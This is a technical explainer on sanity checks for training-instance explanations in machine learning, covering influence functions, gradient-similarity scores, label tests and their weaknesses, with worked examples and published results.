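# Sanity checks for training-instance explanations: label tests, self-retrieval tests, and removal with retraining

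## What training-instance explanations are and what a sanity check can show

A training-instance explanation accounts for one prediction of a machine-learning model by pointing to examples the model learned from. For example, when a classifier labels a photograph "cat", the explanation is a short list of training photographs, implying that the output is "cat" because these training images were cats. Many other methods explain a prediction using only the input. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the pixels that most influenced the output. Training-instance explanations point to the data that shaped the model's parameters, which makes them useful for finding wrong labels or tracing the source of a mistaken prediction. They also suit users who know little about machine learning, since people often justify their own decisions by pointing to past cases.

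Verifying such an explanation is hard because nobody knows which of fifty thousand training images really account for the output on a given photograph. Researchers therefore use sanity checks, which test for a property that any sound explanation should have. Some take very little compute, such as checking whether the returned image has the label the model predicted, or whether the method, given a training image, returns that same image. Another check takes much more compute because it involves deleting the returned images, retraining the model and seeing whether the prediction changes.

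### Query, relevance score and ranking

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, give a definition that covers nearly all the methods in use. The training set has $N$ instances $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, each an input with its label. Training produces parameters $\hat\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss on an instance is $\ell(z;\theta) = -\log p(y \mid x;\theta)$. The query $z_q = (x_q, \hat y_q)$ pairs an input with the label the model predicted for it. The explanation has to account for the predicted label even if it is wrong, such as "cat" for a dog.

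A relevance score $R(z_q, z_i)$ assigns a number to each training instance. Sorting the instances by this number gives the ranking, and the top explanation is the instance with the highest score:

$$\bar z = \arg\max_{z_i} R(z_q, z_i).$$

The explanation then depends on the choice of $R$. Some scores compare features $\phi(x)$, which can be the raw input, the network's last hidden layer, or all hidden layers joined together. Others compare loss gradients. The gradient $g(z) = \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\hat\theta)$ gives the direction in parameter space in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss.

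| Score | Formula | Question behind it |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | $-\lVert \phi(x_q) - \phi(x_i) \rVert^2$ | How close are the two inputs in the chosen features? |
| Dot | $\langle \phi(x_q), \phi(x_i) \rangle$ | How far do the features overlap, counting their size? |
| Cosine | $\cos(\phi(x_q), \phi(x_i))$ | Do the features point the same way, whatever their size? |
| Grad-Dot | $\langle g(z_q), g(z_i) \rangle$ | How much would one small training step on this instance lower the query's loss? |
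| Grad-Cos | $\cos(g(z_q), g(z_i))$ | Would training on the two instances push the parameters in the same direction? |
| Influence function | $\langle g(z_q), H^{-1} g(z_i) \rangle$ | How much would the query's loss rise if this instance were missing from training? |
| Relative influence | $\cos(H^{-1/2} g(z_q), H^{-1/2} g(z_i))$ | The same, with a limit on how far the deletion may change losses in general |
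| TracIn | $\sum_t \eta_t \langle g_t(z_q), g_t(z_i) \rangle$ | How much did training on this instance lower the query's loss along the way? |
| Representer point | $\alpha_i \langle f_q, f_i \rangle$ | How much does this instance add to the model's raw output for the predicted class? |

When the features are raw pixels, the first three scores do not depend on the model, so Hanawa and colleagues include these versions as naive baselines. They also test a Fisher kernel score, which replaces $H$ with the Fisher information matrix.

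The influence function needs a little more explanation. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, carried it over from robust statistics to answer a counterfactual: how would the prediction change if the model had never seen this training point? The direct answer is the leave-one-out effect, $\ell(z_q;\hat\theta_{-i}) - \ell(z_q;\hat\theta)$, where $\hat\theta_{-i}$ are the parameters after retraining without instance $i$. Retraining once for every instance is far too slow. So they give the instance a tiny extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective and work out how the best parameters move, which is $-H^{-1} g(z_i)$ per unit of weight. The chain rule turns this into a change in the query's loss. Deleting the instance amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/N$, and the result is

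$$\ell(z_q;\hat\theta_{-i}) - \ell(z_q;\hat\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{N} \langle g(z_q), H^{-1} g(z_i) \rangle.$$

The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and fully converged training, and deep networks have neither. Koh and Liang found a close match with real retraining for logistic regression on handwritten digits, and a correlation of 0.86 for a small convolutional network that had not converged. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) were more skeptical of the second result in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, because the points in the plot form two groups that follow the overall trend, with little correlation inside either group.

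Sign conventions differ between papers, so they are worth checking. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign in front, which gives a helpful instance a negative score. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, reverse the sign, so a positive score predicts that the model's confidence will drop when the instance is removed. The table uses the reversed convention.

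TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training run. A gradient step on one instance changes the query's loss by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients, and TracIn adds up these changes. The formula in the table uses a few saved checkpoints $t$, with weights $\eta_t$ and gradients $g_t$ taken at each one. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes the representer score alongside the other methods. This score relies on the fact that if the last layer is linear and trained with an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the model's output for a query is exactly a sum over training instances. Each instance contributes the dot product of its last-layer features $f$ with the query's, weighted by $\alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda N}\,\partial \ell / \partial o_i$, where $o_i$ is the model's raw output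 on that instance (for the class in question).

### Similar to the query, or needed for the prediction

These scores support two different claims, that the model treats the returned instances as similar to the query and that the prediction would differ without them. Cosine similarity of hidden layers bears only on similarity, while the influence function estimates how the prediction would change without the instances. Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos bear partly on both claims. Two instances that move the parameters in the same direction are similar in a sense, and this shared direction also predicts the effect of one more training step, but not the effect of deleting an instance and fully retraining.

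The two claims can pick out different instances, as an example from Koh and Liang shows. They trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each, and looked at a test image of a fish that both got right. For a support vector machine working on raw pixels, nearby fish mostly helped the prediction and dogs mostly hurt it. For the Inception network, a deep image classifier, both fish and dogs could help or hurt, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs that the model represented very differently from the test fish. Training images can also hurt predictions of their own class. In a task of separating handwritten 1s from 7s, one training image of a 7 made the model less sure that a test image was a 7. When Koh and Liang dropped the Hessian from the formula, it wrongly rated every 7 as helpful and every 1 as harmful.

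Pezeshkpour and colleagues note in a footnote that similarity is not guaranteed to reflect influence. On their two text datasets, similarity-based and gradient-based rankings correlated only modestly.

Each test should be matched to a claim it can check. The label test checks whether the top-ranked instance has the label the model predicted. The subclass test checks whether it shares the query's finer category, such as "cat" when the model learned only "animal" and "vehicle". Both test similarity. A training instance labeled "dog" would fail the label test for a correct "fish" prediction even if it strongly influenced that prediction. The instance test uses a training instance as the query and checks whether it comes back as its own top explanation. This also mainly tests similarity, but an instance's score for itself, called its self-influence, has a counterfactual reading when it comes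 from the influence function. It is roughly how much worse the model would do on that instance if it had never trained on it.

The removal-and-retrain test deletes the top-ranked instances, retrains the model and measures the change, so it bears on the counterfactual claim. It provides little evidence about similarity, because deleting a near-duplicate of the query may change nothing if many others remain. The model randomization test replaces the trained network with an untrained one and checks whether the ranking changes. It is relevant to both claims because both are about a particular trained model.

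### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a user. The dog behind the "fish" prediction may be a perfectly faithful explanation, but most users would find it baffling. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is more worrying. Hanawa and colleagues cite an earlier report that users had more confidence in predictions when they saw similar past cases than when they saw the contributing features. If that holds generally, a method that returns plausible but irrelevant cats will raise users' confidence as much as one that returns the right cats.

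Hanawa and colleagues use model randomization as their minimal requirement for faithfulness, and the label and subclass tests as minimal requirements for plausibility. By their account, a good result on the label test therefore means that the explanation won't strike users as nonsense, but it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the model.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, use "faithful" more narrowly, for a score calculated using the model's final parameters. They add that a score can be faithful in this sense without being correct. The influence function meets this definition, but TracIn may not, because it uses earlier checkpoints.

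### Where the checks came from

These sanity checks come from several papers. Koh and Liang (2017) scored training e-mails against themselves to find wrong spam labels. Using such self-scores to check the explanation method is a later reading of their idea. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the name and the reasoning in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They compared saliency maps from trained networks with maps from networks whose weights they had randomized, and found that some popular methods produced almost the same map for both. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) made removal and retraining a standard evaluation for input features in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Hanawa and colleagues then applied model randomization to training instances and added the label and subclass tests, in work first circulated in 2020 and published in final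 form in 2021.

Zhang and colleagues classed self-explanation and the consistency of labels and instances as diagnostic checks, which test whether anything has gone badly wrong. They classed removal with retraining as non-diagnostic, along with having people judge whether the returned examples fit.

### What a failure and a pass are worth

A sanity check tests a necessary condition, a property that every sound method must have, so one clear failure is enough to show that a method is unsound. Adebayo and colleagues frame this in terms of invariances, which are changes to the model or data that do not affect the explanation. A saliency map that stays the same when the model's weights are randomized cannot help anyone debug those weights, so it can be rejected for that purpose. The researchers also found that some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a classical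 image-processing tool that uses no model or training data.

Passing a sanity check is much weaker evidence than failing one, and how much weaker depends on how often unsound methods pass. Suppose half of all candidate methods are sound and every sound one passes. If nine in ten unsound methods also pass, a pass raises the probability that a method is sound from 50% to about 53%. If only one in ten unsound methods passes, the probability rises to about 91%.

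A failed sanity check counts against a claim only if passing the check is necessary for that claim to be true. Hanawa and colleagues limit their verdicts to similarity-based explanation, so a poor label-test result for the influence function does not show that it estimates deletion effects badly. A failure can also depend on the experimental set-up. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of model randomization depends on the data distribution. Guided backpropagation, which had failed in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, passed on tasks built to control for this.

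For training instances, the counterpart of the edge detector is easy to build. Take the label the model predicted, and return a random training instance with that label. As a relevance score,

$$R(z_q, z_i) = \mathbf{1}[y_i = \hat y_q] + u_i,$$

where the first term is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise, and $u_i$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. This explainer uses nothing of the model except its final answer. It passes the label test every time. Grad-Cos, the best of the fourteen scores that Hanawa and colleagues compared, averaged 0.996.

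An explainer that picks training images at random from the predicted class does worse on other checks. With five equally common subclasses in each class, it passes the subclass test about one time in five. With 500 training images per class, it returns a correctly classified training image as its own explanation about once in 500 tries. Model randomization may not catch it. When the trained and untrained networks predict different labels, the two rankings are almost unrelated, as the test requires, but they differ mostly because the explainer is random. Running the explainer twice on the same unchanged network would expose this, because much of the ranking would change again. In a removal-and-retrain test, the same random draw is useful as a baseline, called the same-class control. If deleting the images a method chose from the class changes the prediction no more than deleting random images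 from that class, the method's ranking adds no information beyond the label.

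## Testing whether the explanation has the label the model predicted

The label test costs almost nothing once the relevance scores exist. Look up the training label of the top-ranked instance $\bar z = (\bar x, \bar y)$. The explanation passes if that label is the one the model predicted for the query:

$$\bar y = \hat y_q.$$

Hanawa and colleagues introduced this check as the identical class test. They calculate each relevance score's success rate, the share of queries on which its top-ranked instance passes.

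An explanation often consists of several instances, and researchers have extended the test to the top $K$ in two ways. Hanawa and colleagues use a strict version in which all $K$ instances must have the predicted label. Zhang and colleagues use label agreement, the share of the $K$ instances that have the query's label:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\bar y_k = \hat y_q].$$

If nine of ten returned instances match, label agreement is 0.9, but the query fails the strict version of the test. The original formula uses "the label of the test case" instead of $\hat y_q$, and Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether this is the predicted or the true label. The two should seldom differ in their experiments, because they chose datasets on which their models were accurate.

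### Why the predicted label is the target

The choice of label matters when the model is wrong. One of the news classifiers that Hanawa and colleagues trained read the headline "ibm to hire even more new workers" and predicted Business. The dataset's own label was Sci/Tech. Five of the relevance scores returned these training headlines:

| Score | Returned headline | Its label | Verdict against the predicted label (Business) | Verdict against the true label (Sci/Tech) |
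|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | "ibm shrugs off industry blues in q3" | Business | Pass | Fail |
| Cosine, last layer | "tech stocks tumble after chip makers warn" | Business | Pass | Fail |
| L2, all layers | "microsoft foe wins in settlement" | Sci/Tech | Fail | Pass |
| Grad-Dot | "some question speed of intel chief bill" | World | Fail | Fail |
| Fisher kernel | "great white sharks given new protection" | World | Fail | Fail |

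The IBM earnings story is a usable explanation of why the model predicted Business. The model was trained on IBM news labeled Business, and it gave this headline the same label. The Microsoft story would support Sci/Tech, which the model didn't predict. Scoring against the true label reverses the verdict on the first three rows and rewards an explanation of a prediction the model didn't make.

Scoring explanations against the true labels would also mix up the quality of the explanation with the quality of the model. If a method returns an instance with the predicted label on every query, its success rate against the true labels equals the model's accuracy. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, logistic regression was right only 35% of the time, while Grad-Cos returned an instance with the predicted label on practically every query. Against the true labels, Grad-Cos would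 have scored about 0.35 because of the classifier's errors.

However, a test based on the predicted label may reject useful explanations. The same news classifier labeled the headline "tougher rules won't soften law's game" Sci/Tech when the true label was Sports. Cosine similarity of the last hidden layer returned a baseball story, which failed the test although the network's internal features did place the headline closest to a sports story. A developer investigating the error might find this mismatch between features and output more useful than a technology story that passes.

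### How often each score passes

Hanawa and colleagues ran the test on six datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (images), TREC (questions sorted by category), AGNews (news items), Vehicle (vehicles described by 18 numbers) and Segment (images described by 19 numbers). For each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, and for CIFAR10 they added MobileNetV2, an image classifier with 2.2 million parameters. None of the other models had more than about 31,000 parameters. The training sets were also small, from 423 instances for Vehicle to 6,000 for AGNews.

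In each of ten runs, the researchers trained a model on a random subset of the data, drew 500 queries from the test set, and scored every training instance in the subset against every query. They then averaged the success rates across runs. They first trained the CIFAR10 models on the full training set, because accuracy dropped sharply without this step. The images available as explanations were therefore apparently only some of those the models had learned from.

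A success rate is hard to interpret without the chance level. With $C$ equally common classes, an explainer that picks a training instance at random passes with probability $1/C$, which is 0.10 for ten classes and 0.25 for four. The table gives the results for the small neural network on each dataset, and then the average over all the models on which the researchers tried the score.

| Dataset (classes) | Chance | Grad-Cos | Cosine, last layer | Relative influence | Grad-Dot | Influence function | Fisher kernel |
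|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10) | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR10 (10) | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Segment (7) | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| TREC (6) | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| AGNews (4) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Vehicle (4) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
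| Average, all models tried | 0.16–0.17 | 0.996 | 0.888 | 0.779 | 0.701 | 0.372 | 0.226 |

The averages don't all cover the same models. Logistic regression has no hidden layer, so the last-layer cosine has results only for the seven neural networks. The influence function, relative influence and the Fisher kernel have no results for MobileNetV2 because inverting the matrix took too long. Grad-Cos has the best average with or without these models, because its worst result is 0.97.

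The influence function averages 0.21 on the six small networks, against 0.17 for random choice. On four of them it is within about 0.01 of chance, which is no more than the sampling error of a single run of 500 queries. Its overall average is higher because it averages 0.53 on logistic regression. Relative influence scores 0.779 overall but fails almost completely on CIFAR10. The failures come largely from a few training instances with very large gradients, which some scores return for many different queries.

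Cosine similarity between raw inputs, which uses nothing from the model, averages a success rate of about 0.66 on the twelve models where the influence function averages 0.37. On the MNIST network it reaches 0.94, because handwritten 3s look alike and an explainer can find another 3 without using the classifier. On CIFAR10, where two cats may share few pixels, the same baseline drops below 0.30. A high success rate is therefore more informative on photographs than on digits.

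The strict version with ten instances separates the scores more sharply. Averaged over the available models, Grad-Cos still passes on about 96% of queries, while the last-layer cosine falls to 64%, relative influence to 52% and Grad-Dot to 45%. The influence function passes on only 4%. For the CIFAR10 network, the last-layer cosine's pass rate drops from 78% with one instance to 33% with ten, so a user who sees ten images from that method will usually find at least one whose label differs from the predicted one.

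The first version of the paper, *Evaluation Criteria for Instance-based Explanation*, used these rates to decide whether an explanation method passed or failed. To pass, a method had to score at least 0.5 on every dataset, a threshold the paper called "quite loose". How loose it is depends on the number of classes. The threshold is five times the chance level with ten classes and twice the chance level with four. With two equally common classes, a random explainer would score about 0.5.

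### The argument from user distrust

Hanawa and colleagues justify the test by supposing that a user reads the returned instance as an analogy, such as "this is a cat because that similar image was a cat." If the second image is a dog, the analogy no longer supports the conclusion. They argue that a user who sees this will distrust the model, even when its prediction is correct, and cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), who studied why people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

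The first premise is reasonable when a method only displays similar cases, as most of these do. It is less convincing for people debugging a model. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, distinguish three purposes: interpreting a correct prediction, investigating a wrong one and clarifying an ambiguous one. Someone investigating a wrong prediction wants to find the source of the problem, which could be a strange training instance.

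A training instance with a different label from the prediction is a bad analogy, but a matching label is only weak evidence of a good one. The AGNews classifier correctly labeled a headline about a California poll showing John Kerry widening his lead as World. Grad-Cos returned a headline about another poll, with Bush two points ahead of Kerry, and Grad-Dot returned one about a judge adjourning a trial. Both headlines had the label World, so both pass the test, although only the first looks like a reason for the prediction. Raw-input cosine, which ignores the model, returned the same headline as Grad-Cos.

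The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an odd explanation leads to distrust. Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting errors. Users who see a correct prediction with an odd explanation may react differently, for example by ignoring the explanation or blaming the explanation tool. Measuring this would take a user study that keeps the predictions the same and varies only the labels of the returned instances.

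Another problem is that the argument concerns users who wrongly lose trust in a correct prediction, but the test also counts wrong predictions. The CIFAR10 logistic regression was wrong most of the time, and in those cases Grad-Cos still supplied an image whose label matched the wrong prediction. Users should have distrusted those predictions, but the explanations, which pass the label test perfectly, could make them more confident in a mistake.

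The first version of the paper gave another justification, based on how models learn instead of on users. A model can classify an image as a 5 because it saw images of 5s in training, so the prediction depends heavily on training instances of that class. This is correct about the class as a whole, since a classifier trained without any 5s would have had no reason to learn the label. But it doesn't follow that the most important training instance for a given prediction is a 5. There may be so many 5s that no one of them matters much, while a 6 close to the boundary matters a great deal.

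### When an instance of another class is a real reason

A classifier learns the boundary between classes, so training instances from other classes also help determine its predictions. Nematov and colleagues base their explanation method on this. For a two-class problem, the method sorts training instances by whether they have the predicted label and whether an influence function estimates that they support or oppose the prediction. Instances that have the other label but support the prediction form a group called "support by contrast". In a spam filter, this group would include a legitimate message that helps the model recognize a different message as spam.

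Nematov and colleagues criticize ordinary influence functions for almost the opposite reason to the one behind the label test. For one correctly detected spam message, the four most influential training instances were all similar spam messages. They showed a user that similar texts were labeled "spam", but not where the model's boundary between spam and non-spam lies. For correct predictions, Nematov and colleagues therefore show a mixture of direct support and support by contrast. If half of the instances came from each group, label agreement would be 0.5 and the explanation would, by design, always fail the strict top-$K$ test.

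Hanawa and colleagues reply that the test is only a minimal requirement for similarity-based explanations. They note that the same scores can serve other purposes, such as finding bad training data, and warn against using the tests to reject new ideas regardless of context. This reply works for a display that labels an instance as similar. It also works for the contrastive display, which labels an instance as coming from the other class, so users won't mistake it for an analogy.

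The objection still fully applies to anyone who reads the results as a ranking of methods for estimating the effect of deletion. Koh and Liang found that influence function estimates closely matched real retraining for logistic regression on handwritten digits. In the label test, with the same type of model and a smaller sample of the same digits, the influence function's success rate was only 0.26.

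### When the recorded label is wrong

The test relies on the training labels, some of which may be wrong. If an annotator labeled a photograph of a cat "dog", a method that returns it to explain a "cat" prediction fails the test, although a user who saw only the picture would accept the explanation. The method would pass if it returned a photograph of a dog mislabeled "cat", which would confuse the same user.

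If 10% of the training labels are wrong, a method that always finds a picture of the right kind but doesn't use the recorded labels can pass only about 90% of the time. With ten pictures and independent labeling errors, it would pass the strict version about 35% of the time. A method that uses the recorded labels can avoid this penalty, even if some of the pictures it returns are of the wrong kind.

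Mislabeled instances can also displace better explanations. According to Nematov and colleagues, mislabeled or ambiguous instances tend to come up as explanations for any query because they strongly affect the decision boundary. Researchers use a related effect to find labeling errors. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes flipping 10% of the labels and checking whether the flipped instances receive higher self-influence than the clean ones. A relevance score that is good at finding such errors may do badly on the label test because it ranks mislabeled instances highly.

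Hanawa and colleagues agree that an outlier, such as an instance with an incorrect label, may be highly relevant to what the model learned. But they are concerned with users who expect supporting evidence, and an incorrectly labeled instance is poor evidence. Method designers can also prioritize supporting evidence. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) score a set of training instances by how much the model's uncertainty about the query would grow without it. They intend the score to credit instances that make the prediction more certain, not label noise.

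That answers the complaint that the test is unfair to error-finding methods, but it doesn't make the labels more reliable. The model's mistakes cause a similar problem even when every recorded label is right. Suppose the network treats a test image and a training image alike and classifies both as "cat", but the training image is a dog and is labelled "dog". The explanation fails the test even though the similarity is real. The results fit this account. The last-layer cosine scores 0.74 to 0.78 on the Vehicle and CIFAR10 networks, whose test accuracy is 0.77 and 0.72, and 0.97 to 0.99 on Segment and MNIST, where accuracy is 0.98. MobileNetV2 breaks the pattern with a success rate of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.89, which would make sense if it had fitted nearly all of its training images.

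One remedy is to record the model's prediction for each returned instance alongside its label. Seldon's *similarity explanations mnist*, a worked example for a software library, does this for handwritten digits and gives average similarity scores for each true class and each predicted class. If the model predicts "cat" for the query but the returned image is labelled "dog", the model's prediction for the returned image helps locate the problem. If that prediction is also "cat", the mismatch probably comes from a wrong label or a classifier error. If it is "dog", the relevance score has paired the query with an image that the model assigns to a different class.

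### Passing by filtering on the label

The random same-class explainer passes every time, and the same trick works for any relevance score. Keep the score as it is, but allow only training instances with the predicted label:

$$R'(z_q, z_i) = \begin{cases} R(z_q, z_i) & \text{if } y_i = \hat y_q, \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This one-line filter raises the influence function's result on the label test from 0.372 to 1.00, as long as the training set contains the predicted class. The filter may improve what users see, but it doesn't make the underlying score better at distinguishing instances within a class. Zhang and colleagues call the assumption that the labels should agree "over-simplified", and adding this filter is enough to satisfy it.

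Tests for other kinds of explanation have the same weakness. *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* (2023) reports that saliency maps made from random noise easily score high on a check that rewards maps for changing when the model's weights change. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares methods that trace an image generator's pictures back to its training pictures. Given a generated skateboarding scene, every method returned skateboarding scenes, including methods that compared only visual similarity, without using the generator. Plausible top-ranked pictures are therefore weak evidence that a method has captured anything about the model.

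A pass does guarantee one thing about the relation between explanations and predictions. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose a measure called consistency, which is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. If a method passes the label test on every query, two queries that share a top-ranked instance must share a predicted label, so consistency is perfect. For a success rate $s$ below 1, their results give a lower bound. Guessing the prediction from the label of the returned instance is wrong with probability $1-s$, and inconsistency can be at most twice the error of the best guess, so

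$$\text{consistency} \geq 1 - 2(1-s) = 2s - 1.$$

A success rate of 0.996 thus implies a consistency of at least 0.992. But high consistency doesn't imply a high success rate. A method that explained every "cat" with a dog and every "dog" with a cat would be perfectly consistent and fail every label test. The filter passes the label test and is also perfectly consistent, so this guarantee doesn't help detect it.

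Calling the label test a minimal requirement doesn't answer this objection, because a reasonable requirement can still be trivial to meet. The objection matters most when comparing scores that use the training label with scores that don't. Grad-Cos uses a gradient that depends on the training label, while the last-layer cosine doesn't use the label, so part of the gap between 0.996 and 0.888 may reflect access to the label. Access alone isn't enough, since Grad-Dot and the influence function also use the label and do much worse. But finding out whether Grad-Cos picks better instances than a filtered version of the last-layer cosine requires comparing their choices within the predicted class, where both get a perfect score on the label test.

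## Why some relevance scores return instances of the wrong class

Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos use the same gradients, and the only difference is that Grad-Cos divides out their length. Grad-Dot averages 0.701 on the label test, while Grad-Cos averages 0.996. Gradient length accounts for most of the wrong-class explanations, but not for the influence function's failure on CIFAR10.

### How a long vector beats a good match

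Hanawa and colleagues show that three of the weak scores have the same form. Each is a dot product $\langle \phi(z_q), \phi(z_i) \rangle$ between a feature vector for the query and one for the training instance:

$$\phi_{\text{Grad-Dot}}(z) = g(z), \qquad \phi_{\text{influence}}(z) = H^{-1/2} g(z), \qquad \phi_{\text{Fisher}}(z) = F^{-1/2} g(z),$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. The influence function takes this form when $H^{-1}$ is split into two equal factors, one for each gradient. Deep networks lack the strictly convex loss that this requires, so Koh and Liang substitute a convex approximation.

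A dot product equals the two vectors' norms (their lengths) multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. The query's norm is the same for every training instance, so the ranking depends only on

$$\lVert \phi(z_i) \rVert \, \cos(\phi(z_q), \phi(z_i)).$$

Let $z_i$ be a good match for the query and $z_j$ a bad one. No cosine exceeds 1, so the bad match is certain to rank higher if

$$\lVert \phi(z_i) \rVert < \lVert \phi(z_j) \rVert \, \cos(\phi(z_q), \phi(z_j)).$$

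If the bad match's vector is 50 times as long as the good match's, it has a higher dot product with the query at any cosine above 0.02, even if the good match points in exactly the same direction as the query.

An instance with a negative cosine drops to the bottom of the ranking, so one long vector can't rank first for every query, but a few long vectors pointing in different directions can rank first for most of them. Hanawa and colleagues found this pattern in their CIFAR10 network. Training images with very large norms were rare, but the influence function, the Fisher kernel and Grad-Dot selected them almost exclusively, often returning the same image for queries of several classes.

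### Why some gradients are long

Linear softmax regression, the multi-class form of logistic regression, shows where long gradients come from. The model has a weight vector $w_c$ for each class and turns the products $\langle w_c, x \rangle$ into probabilities $p_c$. The residual $r = p - e_y$ is the difference between these probabilities and the correct answer, where $e_y$ is 1 for the instance's label and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w_c$ is $r_c x$. Adding up over the classes gives

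$$\text{Grad-Dot} = \sum_c r_c r'_c \langle x, x' \rangle = \langle r, r' \rangle \langle x, x' \rangle.$$

The norm of a gradient is therefore $\lVert r \rVert \lVert x \rVert$, and dividing by both norms gives

$$\text{Grad-Cos} = \cos(r, r') \cos(x, x').$$

The residual is close to zero when the model gives an instance's label nearly all the probability, and its norm approaches $\sqrt{2}$ when the model confidently predicts another class. With two classes, the residual is 99 times as long when the label gets a probability of 1% as when it gets 99%. Long gradients therefore come mainly from instances the model fits badly, such as mislabeled or ambiguous ones.

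If this account is right, Grad-Dot should do worst when a model fits nearly all of its training data, because the few examples it fits badly then stand out. The label-test results are consistent with this, taking test accuracy as a rough guide to fit. On the seven models with accuracy of 0.81 or less, Grad-Dot's success rate is at least 0.71. On the six more accurate models it is at most 0.55, except for logistic regression on handwritten digits, where it is 0.87. Grad-Dot gets a perfect score on the least accurate model, the CIFAR10 logistic regression, which fits so many images badly that few of them stand out.

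The same factorization holds for the last layer of a deep network, with that layer's input features replacing $x$. *TAKE* (2026), a paper on condensing text datasets, uses this identity and notes that noisy or difficult instances still have large gradients at the end of training. Gradients in earlier layers depend on the residual too, but they don't split neatly into two factors. A network's design can also make mislabeled instances stand out more. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) compares gradient norms after training and reports this effect for batch normalization, a common network component.

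### A three-class example

Suppose a model gives a query image probabilities of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "horse", so it predicts "cat". Two training images are equally similar to the query as inputs, and all three inputs have a norm of 1. The table leaves out the shared input product to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Image | Label | Probabilities (cat, dog, horse) | Residual | Norm | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
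|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | cat (predicted) | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.37 | | |
| Well-fitted instance | cat | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.12 | 0.045 | 0.98 |
| Badly fitted instance | horse | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | (0.05, 0.9, −0.95) | 1.31 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Grad-Dot explains "cat" with an image labeled "horse" that the model misclassifies as a dog. Its score is $-0.015 + 0.18 - 0.095 = 0.07$, and the only positive term comes from "dog". The model gives "dog" some probability for both images, so training on either would lower that probability. This small agreement is enough to give the horse the higher score because its residual is more than ten times as long as the cat's. The norm condition also holds, since the horse's norm times its cosine is 0.19, which exceeds the cat's norm of 0.12. The horse would therefore score higher even if the cat's residual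 were perfectly aligned with the query's. Grad-Cos ignores the lengths and selects the cat.

### Whether the label test is circular for Grad-Cos

The residual's entry for an instance's own label is $p_y - 1$, which is never positive, and its other entries are never negative. If two instances have the same label, their negative entries are in the same position, so every product $r_c r'_c$ is zero or positive and the cosine can't be negative. If the labels differ, the products for those two classes are zero or negative, and only other classes can contribute positive products. With only two classes, every residual is a positive multiple of $(-1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$, so the cosine is $+1$ for matching labels and $-1$ for different ones.

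Hanawa and colleagues stop at the signs, but the separation is complete for any number of classes. Let $q$ be the way the model divides its error among the wrong classes, as shares that add up to 1. The residual is then a multiple of a vector with $-1$ at the label and $q$ elsewhere. For two instances with the same label,

$$\cos(r, r') = \frac{1 + \langle q, q' \rangle}{\sqrt{(1 + \lVert q \rVert^2)(1 + \lVert q' \rVert^2)}} \geq \frac{1}{2},$$

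because the numerator is at least 1 and the denominator at most 2. For different labels the denominator is the same but the numerator is at most $\lVert q \rVert \lVert q' \rVert$, so the cosine is at most $\frac{1}{2}$. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, which rules out ties. Ranking by the residual cosine alone would therefore place every instance with the predicted label above every instance without it, and pass the label test on every query.

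In a linear model, then, only the input cosine can make Grad-Cos fail the label test. If there are two classes and the inputs have no negative entries, as with pixel brightness, the input cosine can't rank an instance of the other class above an instance of the predicted class that overlaps the test input. Grad-Cos then returns the same instance as raw-input cosine restricted to the predicted class, and the trained model contributes only the predicted label.

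Some other scores depend on the labels just as directly. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) tests one that compares gradients of the model's raw outputs instead of its loss. For the query, it uses the output for the predicted class, and for the training instance, it uses the output for the recorded label. In a linear model, this score is zero whenever the predicted class and the recorded label differ.

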